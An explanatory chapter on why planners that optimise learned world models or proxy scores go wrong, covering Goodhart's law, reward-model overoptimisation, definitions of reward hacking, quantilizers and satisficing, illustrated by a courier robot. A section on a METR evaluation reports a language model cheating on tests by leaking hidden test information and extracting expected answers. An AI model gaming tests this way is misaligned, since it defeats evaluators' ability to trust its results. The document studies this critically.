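*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) separates a world model's job of comparing plans that something else has produced from its job of guiding the search for new ones. The paper's test planner steers a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. It improves each plan by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the actions in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest.

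After 10 steps, the plans' real error had fallen from 25.3 to 23.0. After 90 steps, it had risen slightly to 23.4, but the predicted error had kept falling. The gap between real and predicted error grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

The predicted cost of a plan equals its true cost minus the amount by which the model underestimates it. A search can therefore lower the predicted cost by finding a better plan or by finding one whose cost the model underestimates more. The second can be easy even when the model is accurate. Suppose the model's error is a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.01 and a period of 0.01 units of steering. This error can reverse the order of two plans only if their true costs differ by less than 0.02. But its slope reaches $2\pi$, or about 6.3, which can easily outweigh the slope of the true cost and send gradient descent the wrong way.

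To test the model at comparing plans, Liu and colleagues gave it eight candidates at each of 300 points in the maze and executed all of them:

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation with real error | Picked the best of eight | Real error of the chosen plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded training data | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
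| Learned plan generator | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Random guessing would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time. The model was therefore useless at ranking plans that a search had optimised against it, but informative about the others. Some of the difference may arise because optimised plans resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank. But that wouldn't explain why the model overestimated them nine times as much as it overestimated recorded plans.

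The recorded plans were easiest to rank but gave the worst results, since they had been made for other goals. The generator learned from the same recordings to propose plans for the current goal. Liu and colleagues' planner takes a set of the generator's proposals, makes five small gradient steps on each, and uses the world model to pick one. It succeeded 89.1% of the time across three trained models, while the long gradient search succeeded 67.6% of the time and used about 26 times as much computation. Following a single proposal gave a success rate of 44.7%, and using the world model to pick among several raised it to 78.7% even without gradient steps. On two easier tasks, a single proposal succeeded every time, so the world model did not improve the results.

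World models are usually evaluated by their average prediction error, which is a poor guide to how well an agent can plan with them. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state, but only six affect the best action. Some of the others describe a distracting object that moves at random. The researchers took a perfect model and added noise to its predictions of different numbers. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error (0.151 and 0.152), but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with the model that had noise only on irrelevant numbers, and 37% of the time with the one that had noise mostly on relevant numbers.

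They propose to measure decision-relevant error instead:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\sum_j w_j\,(\hat s_{t,j}-s_{t,j})^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat s_{t,j}$ is the prediction for number $j$ at step $t$, $s_{t,j}$ is its true value, and the weight $w_j$ is 0 if the number doesn't affect the decision. Across 55 models, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.84 with success, compared with −0.25 for total error. For the courier, a mistake about whether the bridge is open would add to this measure, but a mistake about the colour of the cars on it wouldn't.

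The accuracy a planner needs also depends on how far ahead it searches. Small errors in the agent's position did no harm when the planner looked one step ahead, because it rounded positions to the nearest square. Over four steps the errors added up, and the same model led to worse choices.

Decision-relevant error has serious limits. Most of the 55 models had artificial noise, and neither measure reliably ranked the seven that had learned from data. The learned model with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4% of the time. Another had learned from random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. Its average error was small, but it never predicted that picking up the key would work, and its planner never reached the goal. An average over recorded data can't show how a model will behave in the rare situations that a search depends on.

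### Comparing the repairs

Tian and colleagues tried several repairs on the same Wall problems, with DINO-WM, CEM and no replanning:

| Repair | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 0.39 |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 0.52 |
| Stop the search early | 0.56 |
| Penalise disagreement among five models | 0.61 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |
| Correct the training data with the simulator | 0.82 |

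Limiting the actions takes little computation, but it lowered success on Cube from 0.64 to 0.61. In that task, the search found sequences of ordinary actions whose outcomes the model mispredicted. Stopping the search early requires a set of test problems to choose the iteration at which to stop, and it loses any improvement from a longer search.

Penalising disagreement requires an ensemble, which is several world models trained separately. The planner scores a plan with each model, averages the scores and subtracts a penalty for how much they vary, for example one standard deviation. If five models predict on-time rates of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 for the courier's shortcut, the average is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the penalised score is 0.6. A road that all five models score at 0.62 is therefore the better choice. This works well when the models' predictions differ for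 unfamiliar plans. But models trained on the same faulty recordings can make the same wrong prediction, which may be why the ensemble helped less than the round-trip check on Wall.

Some uncertainty penalties use distance from the training data instead. The Wall results are evidence against measuring that distance from the predicted outcome, because the bad plans had normal-looking endings. Liu and colleagues keep actions close to a proposal learned from data by penalizing the squared distance between the two. In one test with a fixed set of candidates, success rose from 84.0% with no gradient steps to 94.7% with two, then fell to 90.7% with twenty. But a planner that stays close to its recorded data will miss good plans that the data doesn't contain.

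Collecting broader training data widens the range of actions a planner can usefully consider. Pandya's first model learned only from human demonstrations, which included few examples of what happens after bad actions. Searching with it covered 43.8% of the target, less than the 72.1% covered by following its policy network without search. Pandya then added about 6,000 short simulations that started from the demonstrations with slightly altered actions, and coverage with search rose to 78.4%. The model still overestimated the chosen plans, predicting 10.9 pixels of progress on average when they achieved 1.2. A network trained only to imitate the demonstrations had already covered 78.3%, although the planner completed the task more often, in 32.8% of episodes compared with 23.3%.

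Pandya also kept the learned model for suggesting plans but scored them with an exact simulator, which added 12.2 percentage points. Better predictions may not always help that much. Zhang and Li ranked the small search's final plans by the images they actually led to instead of the predicted ones. This removed about nine tenths of the loss from choosing the wrong plan on PointMaze, but less than a tenth on Push-T, because there the distance between the final image and the goal image was a poor measure of how close the block was to its target.

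## When the goal function leaves something out

Even a planning agent that predicts perfectly can choose the wrong actions if its goal function measures success poorly, as image distance does on Push-T. The intended objective is what the designers want, and a proxy is a goal function that stands in for it.

Suppose the courier's designers want the parcel to arrive on time and undamaged, but their goal function scores only the chance that it arrives on time. The robot's world model is now perfect, so it knows the chance of damage too. It can cross the bridge in five ways:

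| Way of driving | On time (the proxy) | Parcel damaged | On time and undamaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Normal | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Fast | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| Fast, without braking for speed bumps | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Fast, throwing the parcel from the moving van | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

A robot that knows only the first two ways drives normally, and 89% of its deliveries are what the designers wanted. If it learns the third way, it drives fast and the figure falls to 86%. If it learns all five, it throws the parcel and the figure falls to 10%, although its score has risen from 0.90 to 0.99.

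Extra options can't hurt an agent that predicts perfectly and whose goal function matches the intended objective. The old best plan is still available, and the agent switches to a new one only if it is better. If the goal function is a proxy for the objective, the same argument shows only that the proxy's score won't fall, so new options can still lead to a worse result. A bigger search budget can do the same damage by finding a plan the smaller search missed that scores higher on the proxy but is worse for the intended objective.

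### Four ways a proxy fails

The courier's problem is an example of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen.

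The simplest form is regressional Goodhart, where the proxy equals the goal plus some noise. Suppose the courier's goal function is the customer's star rating, which depends on both the service and the customer's mood. The highest-rated plan will usually combine good service with a cheerful customer, so the service will be worse than the rating suggests. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the error is in the goal function instead of the prediction. Manheim and Garrabrant say no inexact measure can avoid it. Demski and Garrabrant call it the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule can correct the estimate. Both can be right, because the correction stops the planner from expecting too much but can't add information that the ratings lack.

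Extremal Goodhart occurs when the search leaves the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. The courier's records may show that customers are happier when parcels arrive earlier, but every recorded delivery took place between nine and five. A planner that maximises earliness will deliver at four in the morning, because the designers fitted too simple a rule to data from a limited range of times. The relationship between proxy and goal can also change abruptly. If the van's shock sensor reads at most 5 g, a jolt of 50 g lowers the robot's score no more than a jolt of 5 g. The parcel-throwing courier is also an extremal case, because driving a little faster than "slow" does improve deliveries.

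Causal Goodhart occurs when the agent changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. On days with light traffic, vans return to the depot early and customers get their parcels on time. If the designers therefore reward an early return, the robot can get the reward by skipping the last street. Light traffic caused both the early returns and the on-time deliveries, so making a van return early doesn't make its parcels arrive on time. Scanning a parcel at the depot is a more direct case, since the robot sets the measure itself.

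Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own goals. If the courier delivers urgent parcels first, senders learn to mark every parcel urgent. Manheim and Garrabrant include in this category the "cobra effect", named after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. The designers of a planning agent are like the authorities who offered the bounty, because they also create an incentive that someone else acts on.

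### What happens to whatever isn't scored

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an incomplete goal function is certain to do harm. In their model, a state of the world is a list of $L$ attributes that a person values, and the person's utility $U$ rises with each one. The attributes compete for limited resources. A function $C$, which also rises with every attribute, measures the resources a state requires, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. The robot's goal function, called the proxy, rises with each attribute it includes but leaves out at least one. The robot keeps increasing the proxy as far as possible.

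The first result is that if the state settles down, every unscored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose one of them were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a scored attribute, which would raise the proxy, so the state couldn't have settled. This happens whenever an unscored attribute uses resources the robot can use elsewhere, even if the proxy doesn't penalise that attribute.

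Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender. The designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose they start at 1 each and the other two at 7, and that no attribute can fall below 0:

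| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy raises utility until it reaches 20. If the recommender keeps optimizing the proxy after that, it loses more utility than it gains, and utility ends up lower than it started.

The loss here is limited because no attribute can fall below 0. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. For every level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact, which in this model means bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level $u$, optimisation ends with utility at or below $u$, provided that an unscored attribute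 can fall far enough. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this condition holds. Each further unit of revenue adds less utility for the resources it uses, while the losses elsewhere keep growing.

The condition fails when one attribute can replace another at a constant rate forever. Suppose the attributes are the balances of two accounts, utility is their sum, and the sum can't exceed 10. A robot that scores only the first account can move 1,000 into it from the second without changing its owner's utility of 10. The possible states with a utility of at least 10 form an infinite line, so they aren't bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the condition fails, at least one incomplete proxy isn't guaranteed to cause harm.

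The other assumptions can fail as well. If the van's suspension protects the parcel at any speed, care doesn't compete with punctuality, and the search gains nothing by sacrificing care. The theorem also assumes that the robot never stops optimising. It describes where optimisation eventually leads, not how soon utility starts to fall, so it can't by itself show that a particular planner with limited computation will do harm.

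### Light and heavy tails

A proxy can mislead a search even if its errors are independent of a plan's true worth. Let a plan's true worth be $V$ and the proxy's error be $X$, so its score is $V + X$. Suppose $V$ and $X$ each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Because they have the same distribution, each makes up half of any given score on average. The highest-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.55 but is worth about 1.77. The highest-scoring of 10,000 scores about 5.45 but is worth about 2.72.

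With unequal variances, the share of the score that reflects true value is $\sigma_V^2/(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2)$, as in Smith and Winkler's correction. The chosen plan is worth less than its score, but a higher score still means a better plan on average, so more search keeps helping.

This depends on the error having a light tail, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. For example, under Student's $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom, doubling the size of a large error makes it only about eight times rarer.

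When $V$ is standard normal, the average worth of all plans that score at least $t$ has a simple form. If $g$ is the density of the proxy score, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X \ge t] = \frac{g(t)}{\int_t^\infty g(s)\,ds}$$

These are the results for the two kinds of error:

| Minimum proxy score | Average worth, normal error | Average worth, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
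| 2 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 2.68 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 15.03 | 0.10 |

With the heavy-tailed error, a planner that requires a score of at least 30 does hardly better than one that picks a plan at random, which would be worth 0 on average. When the error is normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from a plan worth about 5 and an error of about 5. When the error is heavy-tailed, a single huge error is far more likely than a plan worth 5. The heavy-tailed error in the table also has a larger variance, 3 instead of 1, but that isn't the main cause, because a normal error with variance 3 would still leave an average worth of 2.6 at a minimum score of 10.

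Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this happens in general. If the error is independent of the worth and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average worth of plans above a threshold returns to that of an unselected plan as the threshold rises. A heavy tail alone isn't enough. If worth and error follow the same heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, worth still makes up half of the score on average. If the error has a light enough tail and worth has no upper limit, the average worth grows without limit as the threshold rises. Similarly, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds only a very weak Goodhart's law for normal errors, but when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring options.

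So it matters whether real scorers have light or heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open scorers for language models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The distributions mostly looked light-tailed, although one test on random text was ambiguous. They also used an optimiser to search for text with extreme scores, and found none that scored high enough to cause the failure. But the number of possible texts has more than 2,000 digits, so neither method rules out a heavy tail further out.

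A light tail is not enough if the error depends on the worth. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which plans worth between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all other plans have no error. The proxy is then right on average for plans of every worth. Yet nearly all plans with very high scores come from the middling group, because a large error there is far more likely than a truly excellent plan. Selection therefore can't raise the average worth much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues say it falls to 0, but it approaches 1, because the better plans in that group need a smaller error to reach the threshold.)

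### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effects of overoptimisation, which is when a language model optimises a learned scorer too hard. Because human judgments are expensive, they used an existing scorer with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. This "gold" scorer compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those comparisons. They then optimised responses against a proxy and checked the results with the gold scorer.

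They used best-of-$n$ sampling, with the proxy picking the best of $n$ responses, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it writes higher-scoring responses. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method moved from the original policy $\pi_0$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability of response $y$ under the new policy. For best-of-$n$ the divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 3.6 for 100 samples and 10 for 60,000. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gold score followed these curves:

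$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the scorer. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at about 150 samples, loses a third of its gain by 60,000 and loses all of it by 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

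Larger proxy scorers had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score declined more slowly. Scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Normally distributed, independent noise can't explain a falling gold score, because under that noise more optimisation always helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. For example, a scorer may learn that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data but not for very long answers. They expected their language models to be too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might not hold for stronger ones. The experiment leaves out any difference between what people choose in a comparison and what they want,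 because the gold scores were correct by definition.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate scorer. It found that overoptimization still occurs in these methods and that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits them.

Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If responses have normally distributed worth with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ is no more than

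$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. The data limit comes from counting. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ responses, and about $2pM$ of those suit the prompt. The planner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$, and the best of $N$ normal draws exceeds the average by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$.

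Because of the logarithm, adding data helps surprisingly little. With $p = 0.001$ and 300,000 comparisons, the data supports a divergence of 6.4, about the same as choosing the best of 1,600 responses. Ten times as much data raises the divergence to 8.7 and the maximum gain by only 17%. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The bound shows how much gain the comparisons can support, so it levels off and doesn't itself predict a decline.

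Accuracy on ordinary test data is also a poor guide to how well a scorer withstands optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studied scorers that are language models and write out their judgments. Those that reasoned before answering did better on fixed test sets than those that only gave an answer, but they usually did worse when another model trained against them. Some partly trained scorers also gave better results than fully trained ones. Larger scorers helped, even when they were bigger than the model they were training. These results, like the earlier ones, use another learned scorer as the standard of truth.

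### Two definitions of reward hacking

Reward hacking is when an agent gets a high score on a proxy but does badly on the true objective. Researchers disagree about how badly it must do for the term to apply.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. Almost no proxy is unhackable when the agent can choose any policy, including policies that act at random. Even a proxy that puts all outcomes in the right order can fail. In the courier's earlier choice between risking a lost parcel on the bridge and a late one on the main road, scoring lateness at 0.7 instead of its true value of 0.8 was enough to give the worse route the higher expected score.

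Skalse and colleagues trace this to expected return being a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. If two such sums use weights that differ in more than scale, some change in the agent's behaviour will usually raise one and lower the other. If the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. For example, the courier's on-time score is unhackable if the robot can only drive slowly or normally.

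Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less demanding definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which compares the agent with a reference policy, such as the way a human driver behaves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it formally. The proxy $\tilde r$ must first be correlated with the true reward $r$ under the reference policy, which excludes goal functions that nobody would seriously use. It is then hackable if

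$$J_r(\pi^*_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $J_r$ is the expected true return and $\pi^*_{\tilde r}$ is the policy that maximises the proxy. In other words, optimising the proxy leaves the designers worse off than the reference policy would.

Suppose a delivery succeeds if the parcel arrives on time and undamaged, and the reference driver, who goes slowly half the time and normally the other half, succeeds about 85% of the time. A robot with the first three options drives fast and succeeds 86% of the time. Its proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because fast driving scores higher on the proxy than normal driving but succeeds less often, though not by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, because the robot still beats the reference driver. With all five options, the robot succeeds 10% of the time, and the proxy is hackable by both definitions.

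The first definition is useful for proving what no proxy can guarantee. The comparison with a reference policy is usually more relevant to deciding whether to deploy an agent, but only if the reference is a sensible one. For example, the robot that throws parcels would pass if the reference driver lost 95% of them.

### A model that cheated on its tests

In June 2026, the research organisation METR ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. The model often got a passing score without solving the task as intended. In one case, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reports that it detected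 cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on whether the score counts every passing result or only those achieved within the rules. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, and says that the prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

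GPT-5.6 Sol is a trained model, not an explicit planner. During the tests, nobody gave it a written goal function and a search procedure to maximise it, so its behaviour isn't direct evidence about how planning agents behave. It does show that ordinary software tests can leave out much of what their designers intended, and that a current AI system can find the gap. A planner that searched for passing submissions could find the same gap.

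### When a proxy is good enough

Many proxies work well in practice. Delivery companies measure punctuality, and most of their drivers don't throw parcels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so moderate optimisation of an imperfect scorer was better than none.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the robot doesn't waste resources, any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises utility. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The recommender met these conditions at first. Revenue and engagement were at 1, where raising them took few resources, and scoring only those two increased utility until all four attributes had the same sensitivity.

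A proxy is safe over the whole range of plans if its error is small for every one of them. Let $V(a)$ be the true value of plan $a$ and $P(a)$ its proxy score, and suppose they never differ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $a$ is the plan with the highest proxy score and $b$ the truly best one, then

$$V(a) \ge P(a) - \varepsilon \ge P(b) - \varepsilon \ge V(b) - 2\varepsilon$$

The agent loses at most $2\varepsilon$, however hard it searches. The courier's designers could use this bound without adding damage to the goal function. If a speed limiter and a locked cargo door kept the chance of damage below 2% in every plan the robot could carry out, they would lose at most 0.02 by ignoring damage. The limit is 0.02 rather than 0.04 because leaving out damage can only make a plan's score too high.

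It is hard to know that the error is small everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes an error that looks small on tested examples from one with a known limit across all possible policies. Only the second supports the calculation above, because a search is likely to find plans that the tests missed. The paper also argues that a flawed goal function does not necessarily lead to catastrophe, since safeguards may block the harmful actions and people may be able to repair the damage. The courier's on-time score worked well while the robot could only drive slowly or normally, but it stopped working when the robot learned to throw. In that example, the disagreement is about which plans the robot can find and carry out.

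## Deciding how hard to search

If designers can't make the goal function accurate for every plan, they can limit how hard the agent searches. They choose how many plans it compares and how strongly it favours those with the highest scores. The best setting depends on how accurate the scores are.

### Quantilizers

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which picks at random from a set of high-scoring plans instead of always taking the top one. Its designers first choose a base distribution, which gives the probability of each plan under a policy they trust. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary from the research institute where Taylor worked, suggests using actions a person would be likely to take. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the base distribution. When $q = 1$, it copies the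 base distribution. As $q$ approaches 0, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring plan in the base distribution.

Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ under the base distribution. The plans in the top fraction have a total probability of $q$, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by $q$ to make them add up to 1. All other plans get probability 0. The quantilizer's probabilities $Q(a)$ therefore satisfy $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ for every plan. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves that this also holds for a plan on the boundary of the top fraction. If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that plan $a$ does and the score leaves out, then

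$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac1q \sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of its base distribution. If human drivers cause a serious accident on 1 trip in 10,000, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ that uses their driving as its base distribution causes one on at most 1 trip in 100. This bound holds even if the designers don't know which plans are harmful.

Suppose human couriers drive slowly with probability 0.5, normally with 0.45 and fast with 0.04. They drive fast without braking for speed bumps with probability 0.009, and throw the parcel from the moving van with probability 0.001. The goal function still scores only the chance of being on time:

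| $q$ | Score | On time and undamaged | Throws the parcel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.852 | 84.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.905 | 88.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 0.923 | 84.2% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 0.972 | 53.2% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.990 | 10.0% | 100% |

The score rises all the way down the table, but the deliveries are best at $q = 0.5$. To find that setting, the designers need some evidence about damage as well as the scores.

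Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under the same limit on harm. Suppose the designers know only that the base distribution's expected harm is $k$. In the worst case, all of that harm comes from the plan whose probability the agent has multiplied by the largest factor. If that factor is 100, the agent's expected harm is $100k$. To get the highest score without multiplying any plan's probability by more than 100, the agent should multiply the best plans' probabilities by exactly 100 until they sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ does.

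### Choosing the base distribution

The bound is only as good as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution that designers could sample many times without getting a bad action. It suggests training a model to imitate people instead, but the designers then have to check how often the model does harm. For example, they would need about 30,000 trips without an accident to be 95% confident that the accident rate is below 1 in 10,000.

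The bound also limits how often a quantilizer takes rare but useful actions. If people take an excellent new route once in a million trips, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ takes it at most once in 10,000 trips.

Long tasks make the problem harder. If the agent draws from the top tenth at each of ten decisions, it can multiply the probability of a whole sequence by up to $10^{10}$, which makes the bound useless. Drawing once from the top tenth of complete policies keeps the factor at 10, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to many-step problems by adding a penalty to the reward, and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. It assumes that the costs of different steps are independent.

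Carey examined when the guarantee holds. He splits a plan's true value into its score and an unscored part, and assumes that the unscored part isn't too bad on average under the base distribution. If the unscored part can lower a plan's value but raise it by only a limited amount, a quantilizer has the best guarantee. If it can raise the value without limit but lower it by at most a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or taking the top-scored plan. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying is safe. For example, human drivers might sometimes arrive late because they stopped to help an injured cyclist, and the good they do on those trips could offset the damage they do on others. A quantilizer that scores plans on punctuality would drop the helpful trips and keep the damaging ones.

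Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed scores. In the first, a one-legged robot called Hopper was supposed to move forward but was scored on how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned forward and fell over. In the second, a car scored points for being far to the right and stayed on a hill instead of driving to the finish. The third was a pinball game where a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

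The quantilizers learned by imitating the best-scoring human attempts, and they beat the score-maximising agent on all three tasks. One of them, with $q = 0.01$, also clearly beat plain imitation of all the attempts on Hopper, but on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Pinball, one of those two, was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee, so the guarantee was a poor guide to where the method would help. Too little data may be part of the reason, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games.

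### Aiming for enough

An older idea is satisficing, in which the agent accepts any plan that scores above a threshold, but the threshold doesn't determine which of those plans it takes. If the courier accepts any way of driving with at least a 0.9 chance of being on time, four of the five qualify, including throwing the parcel. Picking among the four with equal probability delivers 61% of parcels on time and undamaged. The quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ picks among the same four but delivers 88%, because it keeps the human drivers' strong preference for driving normally.

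MIRI mentions another objection to satisficing, which is that a satisficer could accept a plan to build a second agent that maximises the score. A quantilizer could also choose this plan, but only if the base distribution includes it, and with at most $1/q$ times the probability it has there.

SatisfIA, a research project on agents that don't maximise, replaces the threshold with a target. Its agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal the target, so overshooting is as wrong as falling short. The agent first computes the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state, using the Bellman recursion once with a minimum and once with a maximum. It can achieve any target between those two values if its world model is correct.

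The simplest way to hit the target is to toss a weighted coin between the policy with the highest total and the one with the lowest, but this can be disastrous. SatisfIA gives the example of an agent that must restore the average global temperature to its pre-industrial level and does so by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

SatisfIA's algorithm uses less extreme actions. In its example, an agent can walk to a market, take a bus that gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. At the market it buys either three or six apples. Walking can yield an expected total of 3 to 6 apples, the bus 2 to 4, and staying home 0. If the target is 5, the agent can walk and then buy six apples with probability 2/3 and three otherwise. If the target is 1, it can stay home or take the bus with equal probability, and buy three apples if it reaches the market, for an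 expected total of $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac23 \times 3 = 1$. After each step, the algorithm rescales the target to fit the totals that are still achievable, which keeps the overall expected total equal to the original target.

Usually many policies meet a given target, and some are much worse than others. A courier with a target of 0.85 for on-time delivery can meet it by driving slowly half the time and normally the other half, or by driving slowly 74% of the time and throwing the parcel 26% of the time. The first policy delivers about 85% of parcels on time and undamaged, and the second about 62%. SatisfIA proposes choosing among such policies using general safety criteria, such as limiting how much the agent changes its surroundings. Safety then depends on those criteria, because the proof covers only the expected total.

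### What harder search did to simulated robots

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured how search strength affects a planner with a learned scorer. They used MPPI, which searches harder at lower temperatures. At each step, the planner sampled 256 plans of 20 actions by randomly varying the plan of a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour. The planner used the exact simulator as its world model, so its predictions were correct and any loss from switching to a learned scorer came from the scorer.

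The tasks included two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a robot arm that had to open a drawer, slide a plate or open a window. The scorers learned from pairs of recorded clips. For the walkers, paid or volunteer crowd workers had labelled 2,000 pairs, and their labels matched the true ranking on 73% of HalfCheetah pairs and 64% of Hopper pairs. For the arm, a noisy program supplied up to 2,000 labels. Bakshi and Bose also labelled some drawer and plate pairs themselves, without knowing the true scores.

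They compared temperatures from 3, which they call gentle search, to 0.01, which is hard search. The table gives the average true return:

| Task and labels | Cloned policy | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper, crowd | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 from program | 898 | 1,090 | 707 | 504 |
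| Drawer, 300 from one author | 898 | 1,090 | 851 | 216 |
| Plate, 500 from program | 1,111 | 1,139 | 950 | 436 |

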